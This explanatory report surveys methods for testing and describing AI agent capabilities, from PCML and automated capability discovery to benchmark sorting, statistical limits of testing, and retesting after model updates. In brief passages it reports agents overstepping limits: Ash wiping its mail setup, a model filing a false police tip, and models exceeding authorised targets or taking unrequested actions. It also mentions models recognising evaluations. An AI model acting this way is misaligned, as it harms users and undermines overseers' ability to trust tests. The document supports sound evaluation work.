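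One version, PCML-E, calculates the probability of every state under both models and measures how much the probabilities differ. The other, PCML-S, follows one randomly drawn outcome at a time and scores a point when it reaches a state that is possible in only one of the models. If the real agent reaches such a state, the model in which that state is impossible must be wrong.

The software then tests the real agent with the best sequence it has found. The next test usually starts from one of the states where the previous test ended, preferably one with few recordings. Testing can stop early if 20 tests in a row add nothing new.

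### What PCML found

Bramblett and colleagues ran PCML on several simulated agents. In one setting, GPT-4.1-mini moved around a 7-by-7 grid with lava, two locked doors and a blue key. In another, Llama-3.1-8B chose the moves of a robot that handled four blocks and a cup. A third agent was a conventional planning program that stacked blocks.

| Agent | What it had to do | What the tests showed |
|---|---|---|
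| GPT-4.1-mini | Cross to the north-west quarter of the grid | Succeeds 10% of the time; picks up a key and opens a door, neither of which it needs |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Get the blue key from the south-west quarter | Succeeds 80% of the time from the north-west; fails when it starts near the key |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Put the green block on the yellow one | Succeeds about 6% of the time; picks up the whole tower 40% of the time |
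| Planning program | Put down block A | Always chooses block C if nothing is on it, and otherwise block B |

The blue key result is a good reason to test conditions separately. Someone trying to help the agent would probably start it close to the key, where it fails.

The figure for stacking blocks is only 6% partly because the robot's object detector often mistakes the yellow block for the green one when they are close together. If the vocabulary had a predicate for blocks being close together, the 6% might well split into a higher figure for blocks that are far apart and a lower one for blocks that are close.

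The planning program can put block A on block B when C is free, but the way it breaks ties between equally good plans means that it never does. This habit is easy to mistake for a limit. People can ignore the difference if they only want to predict the program's behaviour, but not if they want to know what a changed version could do. Bramblett and colleagues say that telling preferences from real constraints is still an open problem.

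GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B are small models from 2025 and 2024, and current agents would very likely do better at both tasks. The percentages are useful for showing what the method can reveal, but they shouldn't influence anyone's choice of agent today.

For comparison, the researchers tested the agents with random sequences of 30 capabilities. PCML's descriptions had a variational distance about 60% lower than those from random testing for the grid agent, and about 20% lower for the block-handling robot. The robot was so erratic that planned tests often did not go as planned, which reduced the benefit of planning. PCML's advantage was clearest where the agent had to do things in a certain order. In a simulated world of stackable blocks, for example, random testing needed 19 times as many attempts as PCML to reach the same accuracy.

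These gains are relative, so a description that is 60% closer to the truth than a bad one can still be inaccurate. The researchers also removed rules under which the agent never achieved its intent before measuring accuracy. That would exclude a rule such as "fails when starting near the key". The distances therefore don't show how well PCML predicts outcomes where the agent always fails. A description for users should keep such rules so that readers can tell situations in which the agent failed from those that nobody tested.

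### Why the entries apply only to the places tested

The 2022 method produces one entry for defeating a monster in any cell. Bramblett and colleagues tried to generalise PCML's entries in the same way, by replacing particular places with slots, but the accuracy was poor. The grid agent could pick up the key from some quarters of the grid but not from others, even when the quarters were connected alike, so no general rule about places could be right for both. PCML's final descriptions therefore name each place and object.

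General entries suited the search agents in the 2022 games much better than they suit language models. A program that searches every possible path will get the same result in any two cells that have the same kinds of neighbours. A language model's results may differ between two such cells, because its choices may depend on details that are irrelevant to the task.

This means that descriptions require a lot of testing. The number of situations grows quickly with the vocabulary (20 true-or-false facts allow about a million combinations), and a result from one kitchen may not hold in another. The researchers kept the grid manageable by recording only which quarter the agent and the key were in, but the tests could still take up to 12 hours.

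How far anyone can generalise from tests also has theoretical limits. According to *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, tests can in some cases certify claims about an agent whose results vary by chance across several environments, and the number of tests required depends on how much the environments differ. But the paper proves that tests of a black box cannot, in general, guarantee a rule that must hold in every case, even when the system belongs to a restricted class such as logic circuits of limited size. "Picks up the key from anywhere" is such a rule. A description can report that it held in every test and list the places the tester tried.

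### Letting a language model invent the tests

PCML needs a simulator and a vocabulary, and it has only handled small worlds. Another line of research produces lists of strengths and weaknesses in ordinary prose, which are much less detailed but far broader in scope.

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, have one language model, the "scientist", write tests for another, the "subject". The two can be the same model. The procedure is a loop:

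1. The scientist receives a random sample of earlier tasks and writes a new family of tasks, including instructions and a program that scores the answers.
2. It checks the new tasks for errors and adjusts their difficulty to the subject.
3. The software compares the tasks with the most similar earlier ones, and the scientist discards them if they aren't interestingly different.
4. The subject attempts each remaining task several times. Consistent success counts as a discovered capability, and consistent failure as a failure mode.

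When GPT-4o filled both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 different tasks in 25 groups, from code debugging to legal interpretation, for about ten cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat". A user who had seen only the puzzle would probably have trusted the model to edit the sentence.

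The list was incomplete, since about a fifth of the proposed tasks were still new after 5,000 rounds. It also depended on which model acted as the scientist. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the tasks for the same GPT-4o, the procedure found 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, many of them more abstract, such as designing a language for creatures that navigate by echo. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists. All of these models are now old, but a stronger scientist would still favor some kinds of tasks over others.

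The scoring is a weaker point. Where a task has no single correct answer, a language model judges the result. Human reviewers considered 92% of a sample of tasks clear and valid, and their verdicts on the answers mostly agreed with the automatic ones. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false successes and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86. The automatic judge was slightly too generous, and agreement was lowest on the hardest tasks, where a surprising success would matter most.

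One of the paper's examples shows how this can go wrong. GPT-4o had to work out the shape of an object from descriptions of its front, side and top. The paper presents the model's answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning, but the answer describes a square pyramid that is 3 units high from base to apex and 5 units high in total, which can't both be true of a plain pyramid.

At the end, the scientist writes a report that summarises each group and its notable successes and failures. Lu and colleagues advise using the method alongside existing tests, not in place of them. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) similarly uses a scientist model to look for tasks likely to reveal surprising abilities or failures.

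### Sorting the results of an existing benchmark

Inventing new tests isn't always necessary, because a benchmark may already contain thousands of results that its overall score hides. *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts these results into a tree of abilities. A language model first writes a short description of the ability that each question requires. The software then groups similar descriptions and keeps dividing the groups until it reaches single questions. Finally, the language model names every group, working from the bottom of the tree up.

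On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions in a group about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those in a group about using trigonometry to analyse shapes.

The software uses a statistical test to decide which groups are real weaknesses. Suppose the user is looking for abilities with less than 60% accuracy. If the model gets 8 of 20 questions right, the evidence is inconclusive, because a model with a true accuracy of 60% would get 8 or fewer right about 6% of the time. With 16 of 40, the chance falls below 1%. The software also checks the subgroups. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic, the report should name abstract algebra, not algebra as a whole. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for running many tests at once, so a long list of weaknesses probably includes a few that are due to chance.

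A low score can also come from a flaw in the benchmark. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, EvalTree found a group of requests on which much weaker models ranked above GPT-4. Many of the requests were toxic. GPT-4 had refused them while the weaker models complied, and voters tended to prefer compliance.

Two successors from 2026 change how the software forms its groups. *CRAFT* points out that EvalTree sorts whole questions, so it can show that a model struggles with a kind of question but not which part of the answer was missing. *CRAFT* instead sorts individual marking criteria, so one legal question can count towards several abilities, such as applying an exception in a statute.

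Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, object that questions on the same topic needn't be equally hard for a model. In their method, a language model proposes several ways of dividing the questions, and the software picks one largely by how well it separates successes from failures. For a single model, the software measures this by how much the division reduces the variance of the results. Suppose a model answers half of 100 questions correctly, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a division produces two equal groups with 90% and 10% correct, the variance within each is 0.09, a reduction of 0.16. If both groups still have 50% correct, the reduction is zero, even if the topics sound sensible.

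Chen and colleagues tried this on five recent models. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the models scored 20 to 33 percentage points lower on the weak groups that TIDE found than they did overall, compared with 4 to 22 points lower for EvalTree's groups. But on a test of academic knowledge, EvalTree found a much deeper weakness in DeepSeek-V3.2 than TIDE did.

Dividing a test into narrow topics leaves few questions in each. On the same knowledge test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.8% on contract law and GPT-5.4 scored 88.9%. These scores match 7 and 8 correct answers out of 9, so the gap could be a single question. There may have been more than 9 questions, but readers need to know the number before they use these scores to choose a model for contract work.

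### What the prose lists leave out

| | 2022 method | PCML | Automated Capability Discovery | EvalTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Vocabulary and simulator | Vocabulary and simulator | A model that writes tasks | An existing benchmark |
| Has covered | Small games | Small simulated worlds | 1,330 text tasks in one run | Whatever the benchmark covers |
| Conditions | Yes | Yes, with alternatives | Only the kind of task | Only the kind of task |
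| Side effects | If the vocabulary covers them | The same, with probabilities | No | No |

A great advantage of the prose methods is that nobody needs to define predicates or build a simulator first. They can also reveal a weakness that no tester would have thought to include in a vocabulary.

The lists produced by Lu and colleagues leave out the agent's surroundings. "Struggles with trigonometry" is a kind of condition, but it concerns the request, while an agent's success often depends on the state in which it starts, such as whether the user is signed in or how close the agent is to the key. Lu and colleagues tested only single answers to written questions, which have no such state. For the same reason, their lists contain no side effects, and a score of 0 or 1 couldn't record them. A planning program couldn't use the lists to work out a longer errand, because they don't specify what is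 true after each task.

*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) covers effects that depend on the situation and effects on objects that the command doesn't mention. For example, moving a tray also moves every cup on it. The method still needs a list of actions to start from.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) creates a vocabulary for describing agents that work with text, which lacked one. A language model reads recordings of an agent's work, sorts the actions and their results into categories, and merges categories that mean the same thing. A second program turns the labelled recordings into a Markov chain, a map of situations that gives the probability of moving from one to another. The researchers used 20 recordings for each task in a security-testing exercise. The maps showed habits that are hard to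 see in raw logs, such as a type of step that often led to a malformed command, and unnecessary checks after the agent had the information it needed.

Such a map describes how an agent approached one task, which is narrower than what it can do. It is also based only on observing the agent, so it has the same weakness as any log of past work. But its categories could serve as a first draft of a vocabulary, which a person would check before using it in tests like PCML's.

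A tester with limited time could let a language model propose a wide range of requests, then check conditions and side effects only for the capabilities that users will rely on or that could do damage. The resulting description would be detailed in some places and sketchy in others, and the tester should label which parts are which. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026) labels its profiles of language models this way, separating measured scores from predicted ones and stating how uncertain each prediction is.

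The broad search is riskier with agents than with chatbots. Lu and colleagues ran the programs their scientist model wrote in isolated containers and instructed the model not to use the internet. Anthropic's false police tip came from a model that was inventing its own tasks on live websites.

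## Checking a description and keeping it current

An entry based on five test runs looks the same as one based on 5,000, and an entry that was right in March looks the same after the developer replaces the agent's underlying model in April. Before relying on an entry, a reader needs to know how many runs support it, what situations those runs started from, and which version of the agent the tester used.

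### How many runs a rare outcome takes

If an outcome has probability *p* on every run and the runs are independent, the chance that it never occurs in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Probability of the outcome | Chance that 5 runs miss it | Chance that 25 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 7% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 28% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 299 |
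| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 2,995 |

QACE ran each query five times and PCML ran each one 25 times, so with either method, the runs of a single query would usually miss an outcome that occurs 1% of the time.

The numbers in the last column are close to 3 divided by the probability. Conversely, a tester who sees no spilled drinks in *n* runs can be 95% confident that the spill rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 12% after 25 clean runs and 1% after 300.

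Some developers measure much rarer events. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) estimates that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of the model's replies in ordinary use would break the company's harassment policy. A tester would need about 35,000 random replies for a 95% chance of seeing one violation. OpenAI could make this estimate because it had a large collection of past conversations, which few outside testers have. It had the new model rewrite the last reply in each conversation and used software to label the results.

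Varying the starting situation often reveals more than repeating the same test. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file only when two folders have the same name, and then only half the time. If 2% of cases have matching folder names, the agent deletes the wrong file in 1% of runs overall, but five runs with matching names have a 97% chance of exposing the fault. Because a fault can depend on the starting situation, 300 runs from one situation are weak evidence about any other. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks each question in six wordings but counts the six answers as one unit because they tend to agree.

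### Why a good average can hide a costly outcome

As the door-opening entry showed, a description can omit a serious outcome and still have a small variational distance, because the measure ignores how much each outcome matters. Suppose an entry leaves out a 1% chance that the agent deletes a folder. If each successful run saves five minutes and restoring the folder takes ten hours, 100 runs will on average save a little over eight hours and lose ten. Someone relying on the entry would wrongly conclude that the agent saves time. Readers should therefore look for an accuracy figure and a list of the worst outcomes the tester searched for, with the number of runs used to search for each.

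### What a finite number of tests can establish

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski work out which claims about a black box a tester can ever confirm. The answer depends on whether the claim is about an average or about every case.

"The robot completes 84% of orders at the harbour cafe" is a claim about an average. A tester can check it without knowing how the robot works, by drawing orders at random from the cafe's usual mix. The measured rate approaches the true rate as the number of tests grows, and halving the margin of error takes about four times as many tests.

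A claim about several cafes can take much more testing to check. The tester has to start again at each cafe if they have nothing in common, but can use one set of tests for all of them if their orders overlap. Suppose 80% of orders at the harbour cafe are for cans and 20% for plates, while the station cafe has the opposite mix. The tester uses half cans and half plates, then reweights the results. For the harbour cafe, each can counts 1.6 times (0.8 ÷ 0.5) and each plate 0.4 times. For the station cafe, the weights are swapped. If the robot succeeds with 90% of cans and 60% of plates, the estimates approach 84% for the harbour cafe and 66% for the station cafe as the number of tests grows.

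Wu and colleagues prove that the number of tests needed grows at most in proportion to

(1 + *V*) × log(*m*/δ) / ε²

Here *m* is the number of environments, ε is the allowed error, and δ is the allowed chance that any of the estimates is off by more than ε. *V*, the χ²-radius, measures how badly the best single mix of tests fits the environment it suits least. It is 0 if all the environments are identical, 0.36 for the two cafes above, and *m* − 1 for *m* environments with nothing in common. Ten similar cafes can therefore need little more testing than one, while ten unrelated cafes need about ten times as much. Looking only for the worst cafe doesn't help when the cafes are unrelated, because the tester has to measure them all to find it.

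The theorem assumes that the tester knows the mix of tasks in every environment. A cafe owner can count orders, but nobody knows in advance what the users of a general-purpose agent will ask for. An average for such an agent holds for the mix of tasks used to calculate it, so the description should list that mix.

### Claims that an agent never does something

"The agent never deletes a file without asking" is a claim about every case, and the result for such claims is negative. The proof compares a program that never fails with one that fails only on a single, randomly placed block of consecutive inputs.

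Suppose a program fails only on a block of 1,001 consecutive inputs out of about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰). A million tests have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting the block. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help, because every test outside the block passes and gives no hint of where the block is. Knowing that the program is small doesn't help either, because even a small program can check whether its input lies between two numbers.

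This is a worst case, and it doesn't show that real agents have such faults. But a condition nobody thought to test, such as a nearly full disk, could act like the block. Wu and colleagues expect the result to extend to the neural networks behind language models. They also describe an exception, a family of functions where any two members differ on exactly half of all inputs. Twenty random tests would miss a wrong member of that family only about once in a million times. A tester who wants to claim "never" needs similar knowledge of how untested cases relate to tested ones.

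A tester can usefully report a result such as "deleted no files in 300 runs from these 40 starting situations". A stronger promise has to come from a restriction that someone can inspect, such as an account with read-only access to the files. The restriction has to apply to the files themselves, because an agent without a deletion tool may still do damage another way. An agent called Ash, for example, had no tool for deleting email and wiped its mail setup instead.

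OpenAI's results show that a model with no failures in one test can still be flagged for misbehaviour in another. The company's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

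A description should also give the number of tests behind any such percentage. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card didn't include the number of items in its test for invented facts. A result of 0% means little without that number. If the test had only 25 items, for example, a system that invents facts 12% of the time could still pass all of them.

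### Assumptions that fail outside the laboratory

The methods that produce detailed descriptions assume that the tester has an accurate simulator they can reset, a full view of the state and an adequate vocabulary, and that the agent stays the same. Each of these assumptions can fail in ordinary use.

The version of a model used for testing may behave differently from the one people use, even when the developer offers it as a match. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's chat window with the API, the interface that lets programs call a model directly and that most testers use. They ran 56 conversations in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. OpenAI's documentation presents the API versions they used as a way to evaluate the chat models, but GPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the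 chat window as through the API. For GPT-5 the differences were smaller and the API version behaved better than the chat version, so a tester couldn't apply the same correction to both models.

Websites change too. *TimeWarp* (2026) tested web agents on six versions of the same sites, including one that lacked a table of contents and had its search box in an unusual place. For 75% of the goals, an agent built on a small model, Qwen-3 4B, succeeded on at least one version but failed on another. A stronger agent would probably cope better, but a description of any web agent should include the date the tester used each site.

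Resetting keeps the runs independent. In a real mailbox, each run starts with whatever the previous one left behind, such as sent messages, so the calculations in the table above no longer hold. Testers can avoid this by restoring a disposable copy of the account before every run.

Testers often see only part of the state. Someone who checked only Ash's machine after the reset would have recorded the email as gone, although it was still on the provider's server. If testers don't check a system, the description will omit any side effects there, however many times they run the test. Testers can avoid this by inspecting the affected accounts and servers directly, without relying on the agent's report.

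A vocabulary that is adequate in the test setting can fail elsewhere. To check for this, someone who didn't write the description can draw up new tasks from the place where people will use the agent, then compare the outcomes expected from the description with the actual ones.

Even a well-built test can give misleading results if the agent recognises that it is being tested. Kaplan cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Kaplan looked for this effect in his own experiments and found no sign of it, but couldn't rule it out.

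Hosted models can change without a new name. Kirgis and colleagues tested a model twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that its balance of harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked several chatbots daily for a month. On some days, Claude Sonnet 5's stated knowledge cutoff was August 2026 instead of January 2026, and its answers to the study's questions shifted on exactly those days.

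### Differential assessment: retesting only what may have changed

Retesting everything after each change to an agent would be safest but slow. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) presents a method for deciding what to retest, using the old description and a short record of the updated agent's behavior.

One example is a rover that collects rock samples. According to its old description, it needs a battery that is at least half full to collect a sample. After an update, it needs a full battery. Mission planners who don't know this would keep sending it out half charged and get too few samples.

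The software works as follows:

1. **Look for contradictions.** It flags every condition or effect in the old description that doesn't fit the new record. This catches abilities the agent has gained. If the old entry had required a full battery and the record showed the rover collecting a rock at half charge, the software would flag the battery condition.
2. **Look for detours.** A record of successes doesn't show what the agent can no longer do. The software therefore needs records in which the agent took the shortest route it could find. It works out the shortest route for the same start and finish under the old description. If the old route is shorter, the agent has lost something. At half charge, the old description might allow the rover to collect the sample at once, while the updated rover has to recharge first. The software finds the first step at which the two routes part and flags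 all the conditions and effects of that command.
3. **Test the flagged places.** It settles each one with queries, as in the agent interrogation algorithm.
4. **Keep the rest.** Everything it did not flag stays as it was, apart from details that the record itself settles.

Nayyar and colleagues tried this on six agents from planning competitions. They made each "old" description by randomly altering the agent's true rules, and gave the software a record of only ten steps. When they altered half the places, the software needed 61 queries for the rover agent, while the full interrogation algorithm needed 316 to reach the same accuracy. For Gripper, the smallest agent, the software needed 6.5 queries and the full algorithm needed 15. The software needed more queries when the researchers had altered more of the rules.

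The differential method can miss changes because it only questions places that the record gave it a reason to flag, whereas full interrogation ends with a completely correct description. Its results were nearly accurate for two of the agents with up to 40% of places altered. With more than half altered, accuracy was at least 70% for five of the six agents, which is too low to rely on. Nayyar and colleagues leave open how much change justifies starting from scratch. A longer record would help because it gives the software more chances to detect a contradiction.

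The method also assumes that the agent's actions have fixed results, that the old vocabulary is still sufficient, and that the agent reliably takes the shortest route. An agent based on a language model may take a detour for no reason, so a longer route doesn't show that it has lost an ability. For these agents, the direct way to find lost abilities is to rerun tasks they used to complete.

### What changes between versions of language-model agents

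A new version of an agent can score higher and still fail at things the old one did well. If the old version completes 70 of 100 tasks and the new one completes 80, the new one may have gained 20 tasks and lost 10, which leaves anyone who relied on those 10 worse off.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) use the term "negative flips" for tasks that an old model version solved and the new one fails. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved 43 to 125, depending on the pair of versions, and the new ones failed 10 to 17 of those. Sheng and Lu also looked for a signal, such as the new model's confidence, that would predict these failures. No signal was best for every kind of task and every update, so a tester can't use one to decide which previously solved tasks don't need retesting. These were small open models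 with reasoning switched off, and current agents may have fewer negative flips.

The wording of the instructions affects how much is lost when a model is updated. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 lost 4.8% of the earlier correct judgments with one prompt and 11.5% with another. The surrounding software also matters. *AgentSPEX* (2026) reports that when two coding agents switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, one's success rate fell from 78.0% to 71.2% and the other's from 76.8% to 75.6%, a drop small enough to be chance. The paper promotes a rival framework, but its figures are a reason to test the whole agent and not only its model.

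A model's habit can also disappear in one version and return in a later one. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined whether models keep the small tests that programmers write inside a program's documentation. Claude Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept all of them.

Side effects have moved in both directions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't asked for, though the rate was low. GPT-6 Astra then did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test of unsafe behaviour while operating a computer:

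| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Model without extra safeguards | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| With automatic review of its actions | 4.3% | 1.8% |

OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke misbehaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. But adding a safeguard to the old model removed most of the misbehaviour, so switching that safeguard off changes the agent almost as much as replacing the model.

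An old description can still be useful after a model update. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether each of five stored procedures for zooming in on a screenshot before clicking was still worth using after a move from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5, and from Sonnet 5.5 to Opus 5.5. No procedure clearly switched between helping and hurting. The kind of software on the screen made a much larger difference than the change of model, with the same procedures raising accuracy by 10 to 18 percentage points on one benchmark and lowering it by up to 10 on another. In three of the four settings, keeping the old decisions about which procedures to use worked as well as the best possible choice. The study covers only moves to a larger model from the same company. Because it found no clear reversals, it couldn't test how well retesting catches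 them.

### Telling a real change from noise

Suppose the cafe robot picks up 35 of 50 items before an update and 30 of 50 after it. Chance could easily produce this drop from 70% to 60%, because the standard error of the difference is about 9.5 percentage points. A tester would need roughly 350 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test one day and failed one test the next, though the model name was the same. The paper suggests that the provider had changed something without announcing it. That is possible, but a single failure could also be ordinary variation.

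Kaplan recommends first running the unchanged version of the agent twice. The difference between the two sets of results shows how much variation to expect when nothing has changed. The tester then gives the changed and unchanged versions the same tasks. If no change appears, the tester reports how large a change the test could have missed.

Results for separate capabilities should stay separate. In Kaplan's preliminary run, an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't move, although two of the seven had clearly shifted. A change can also be hidden under some settings. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice that was partly harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, they looked normal until that share reached 90%. A description tested with reasoning on may therefore not hold for a user who turns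 it off to save money.

### When to retest

An entry expires when a result contradicts it, or when the agent, its settings or its surroundings change in a way that could make the entry wrong.

| What happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| New model, instructions, tools, permissions, safeguards or reasoning setting | Before further use, retest serious side effects in full and rerun a saved set of tasks |
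| Redesigned website, new kind of task or new data | Retest the entries that depend on it |
| An outcome that the description rules out | Stop relying on the entry until someone has retested it |
| Results that the stated probabilities make very unlikely | The same |
| No known change, but somebody else hosts the model | Rerun the saved tasks on a regular schedule |

Looking for the contradictions takes no extra work, because they turn up in ordinary use. If the cafe robot succeeds in three or fewer of ten attempts with all conditions met, its listed success rate of 70% is probably out of date, since a robot with that rate would do so badly only about 1% of the time.

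The saved set should contain the tasks that users depend on and every serious failure found so far. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a similar fixed set, which runs automatically after a change of model, prompt templates or document collection. Easy tasks should stay in a set used to check a description, even though they make it larger, because people are least likely to supervise an agent on something it has always done correctly. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) describes a method that favours tasks of medium difficulty, but it does so because tasks that nearly every agent passes do little to rank agents.

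Replaying old recordings takes fewer resources than running the tasks again, but it tests less. In a recording, the old version chose the earlier steps, and the new version might never have reached the same point. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they gave new models the zoomed-in images that the old model had selected. The results fell short mainly where the old model had zoomed in on the wrong part of the screen.

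How strictly to apply the rule depends on what the agent could damage. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its model version changes, discarding the old baseline, and reinstating the agent only after new tests. It allows no exceptions at the two highest risk levels. That makes sense for an agent that can move money or delete records. The user of an agent that drafts slides could keep working while the saved tasks run, and mark each entry not yet retested with the model version it came from.

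Users can also control when some changes happen. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) advises fixing the agent to a specific model version and recording that version's identifier with every decision. The scheduled tests are still necessary because the provider may change a hosted model without notice. If there is a sudden run of failures, a tester can use the log to see whether it began on the day the identifier changed.

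## Presenting a description so that users predict correctly

A correct, up-to-date description can still be useless if readers misunderstand it or forget the part that matters. Someone who reads the `pick-item` entry may remember that the robot picks things up 70% of the time, but not that it can't try again once its battery is flat. Writers need to test a description on people to find out whether it works.

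### Testing a description on people

A basic test has five steps:

1. Randomly divide people into two groups. Give one group the description and the other whatever users would otherwise have, such as a list of commands or the developer's web page.
2. Show both groups new situations and ask what the agent will do in each.
3. Run the agent in the same situations, several times if its results vary, and score the predictions.
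4. Record how long people take to answer.
5. Ask people which tasks they would hand over, with a small bonus at stake. Count both the tasks they wrongly hand over and the tasks they wrongly keep.

If the agent succeeds in 90% of the test situations, someone who always predicts success will score 90% without understanding the agent, so the tester should score predictions separately for successes and failures. A good question for the cafe robot would put the robot at the counter and the can on the red table, to test whether people know that `pick-item` won't send the robot to the table. Where outcomes vary by chance, the tester can ask how many of ten attempts will succeed.

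Researchers also study mental models by asking people to explain a system in their own words or to rate how much they trust it. *Human Mental Models of Self, Others, and AI Agents*, a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, infers how much people rely on an AI by statistically modeling when they accept its advice or intervene in what it is doing. There is no agreed standard for measuring mental models. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review, found it unclear how people and AI agents come to have similar mental models and how to quantify them. Prediction is the most relevant measure for a capability description, because the description exists to help people predict.

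### The 2022 study of capability descriptions

Verma and colleagues tested the descriptions their software had produced for the Zelda-like game. They recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned 54 to each of two groups. Everyone read the rules of the game. The capability group then read descriptions of six capabilities: going next to Ganon, going next to the key, going next to the door, defeating Ganon, picking up the key, and opening the door. The primitive action group read what each keyboard key does, in a similar "if this holds, then that happens" form.

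Participants first chose a short phrase to summarise each entry, and the capability group had eight to choose from. Everyone whose answers counted chose correctly for the same four of the six capabilities. Of these participants, 91% chose correctly for going next to the door and 84% for picking up the key. The other 16% thought the key entry meant breaking the key. The survey then used each person's phrase as the name of the capability, so anyone who had misread an entry carried the mistake into the later questions.

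Both groups then answered the same five questions. Each question showed two pictures of the game and asked which sequence would take Link from the first situation to the second. The capability group chose between sequences of capabilities, and the primitive action group between sequences of key presses. A sixth question contained its own answer, and the researchers discarded the responses of anyone who got it wrong. That left 43 people in the capability group and 41 in the primitive action group. (The paper gives the number of discarded responses as 23, but the group sizes imply 24.)

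The capability group answered each of the five questions faster on average, and each difference was statistically significant (Student's t-test, *p* < 0.05). The group also got more answers right, but the paper shows accuracy only in a chart and reports no significance test for it. The evidence is therefore stronger for speed than for accuracy, although accuracy matters more for safety.

Some of the time saved probably came from the key-press answers being slower to follow. In the paper's example, one of them is 13 presses long, which takes a while to trace across a grid. The study shows that capabilities are a better level of description than keystrokes, but not that entries with preconditions and effects work better than a paragraph of prose or a few minutes spent watching the agent play.

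Predicting a game is also much easier than using an agent safely. Participants answered questions about what Link *can* do, not what the agent *will* do. Every capability worked every time, and a wrong answer did no damage. Someone using a real agent has to notice when a condition isn't met, weigh a 20% risk of a flat battery, and decide whether to hand over the task. The same game could test some of this if researchers made some outcomes random and paid people according to whether they were right to let the agent proceed.

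### Clips of the moments that matter

Users may find it easier to watch an agent than to read rules about it, but most of what an agent does is uneventful, so someone has to decide what to show them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "policy summaries" for the results of methods that select which behavior to show.

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) selects moments from an agent's play using its Q-values, which are the agent's estimates of how much future reward each possible action will bring. The importance of a state is the Q-value of the best action minus that of the worst. In Pac-Man, the difference is large when a ghost is close and a wrong turn would be fatal. From 50 games played by each agent, the software kept the five most important moments and turned each into a clip of 40 consecutive states.

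The researchers trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 respectively. Participants watched clips of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents whenever they picked the better one. Some clips showed important moments, and others showed random moments or the start of play. A second experiment added a version of the software that selected clips, designed to avoid choosing several similar moments.

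| Clips compared | Participants | Odds ratio for choosing the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Important moments against the start of play | 40 | 12.1 |
| Important moments against random moments | 40 | 2.4 |
| Important moments against random moments, second experiment | 48 | 3.1 |
| Important and varied moments against random moments | 48 | 5.2 |

If half the participants chose correctly with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.4 would mean that about 70% chose correctly with important clips, and a ratio of 5.2 would mean that about 84% did.

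The start of play was particularly misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. The best agent seemed to take more risks early on, and some viewers concluded that it would soon lose. A user who watches a new agent for only the first few minutes could easily make the same mistake.

People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they chose. In the second experiment, they chose better with important moments than with random ones but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it has left out. A tester who only asks users whether a description helped could therefore get the wrong answer.

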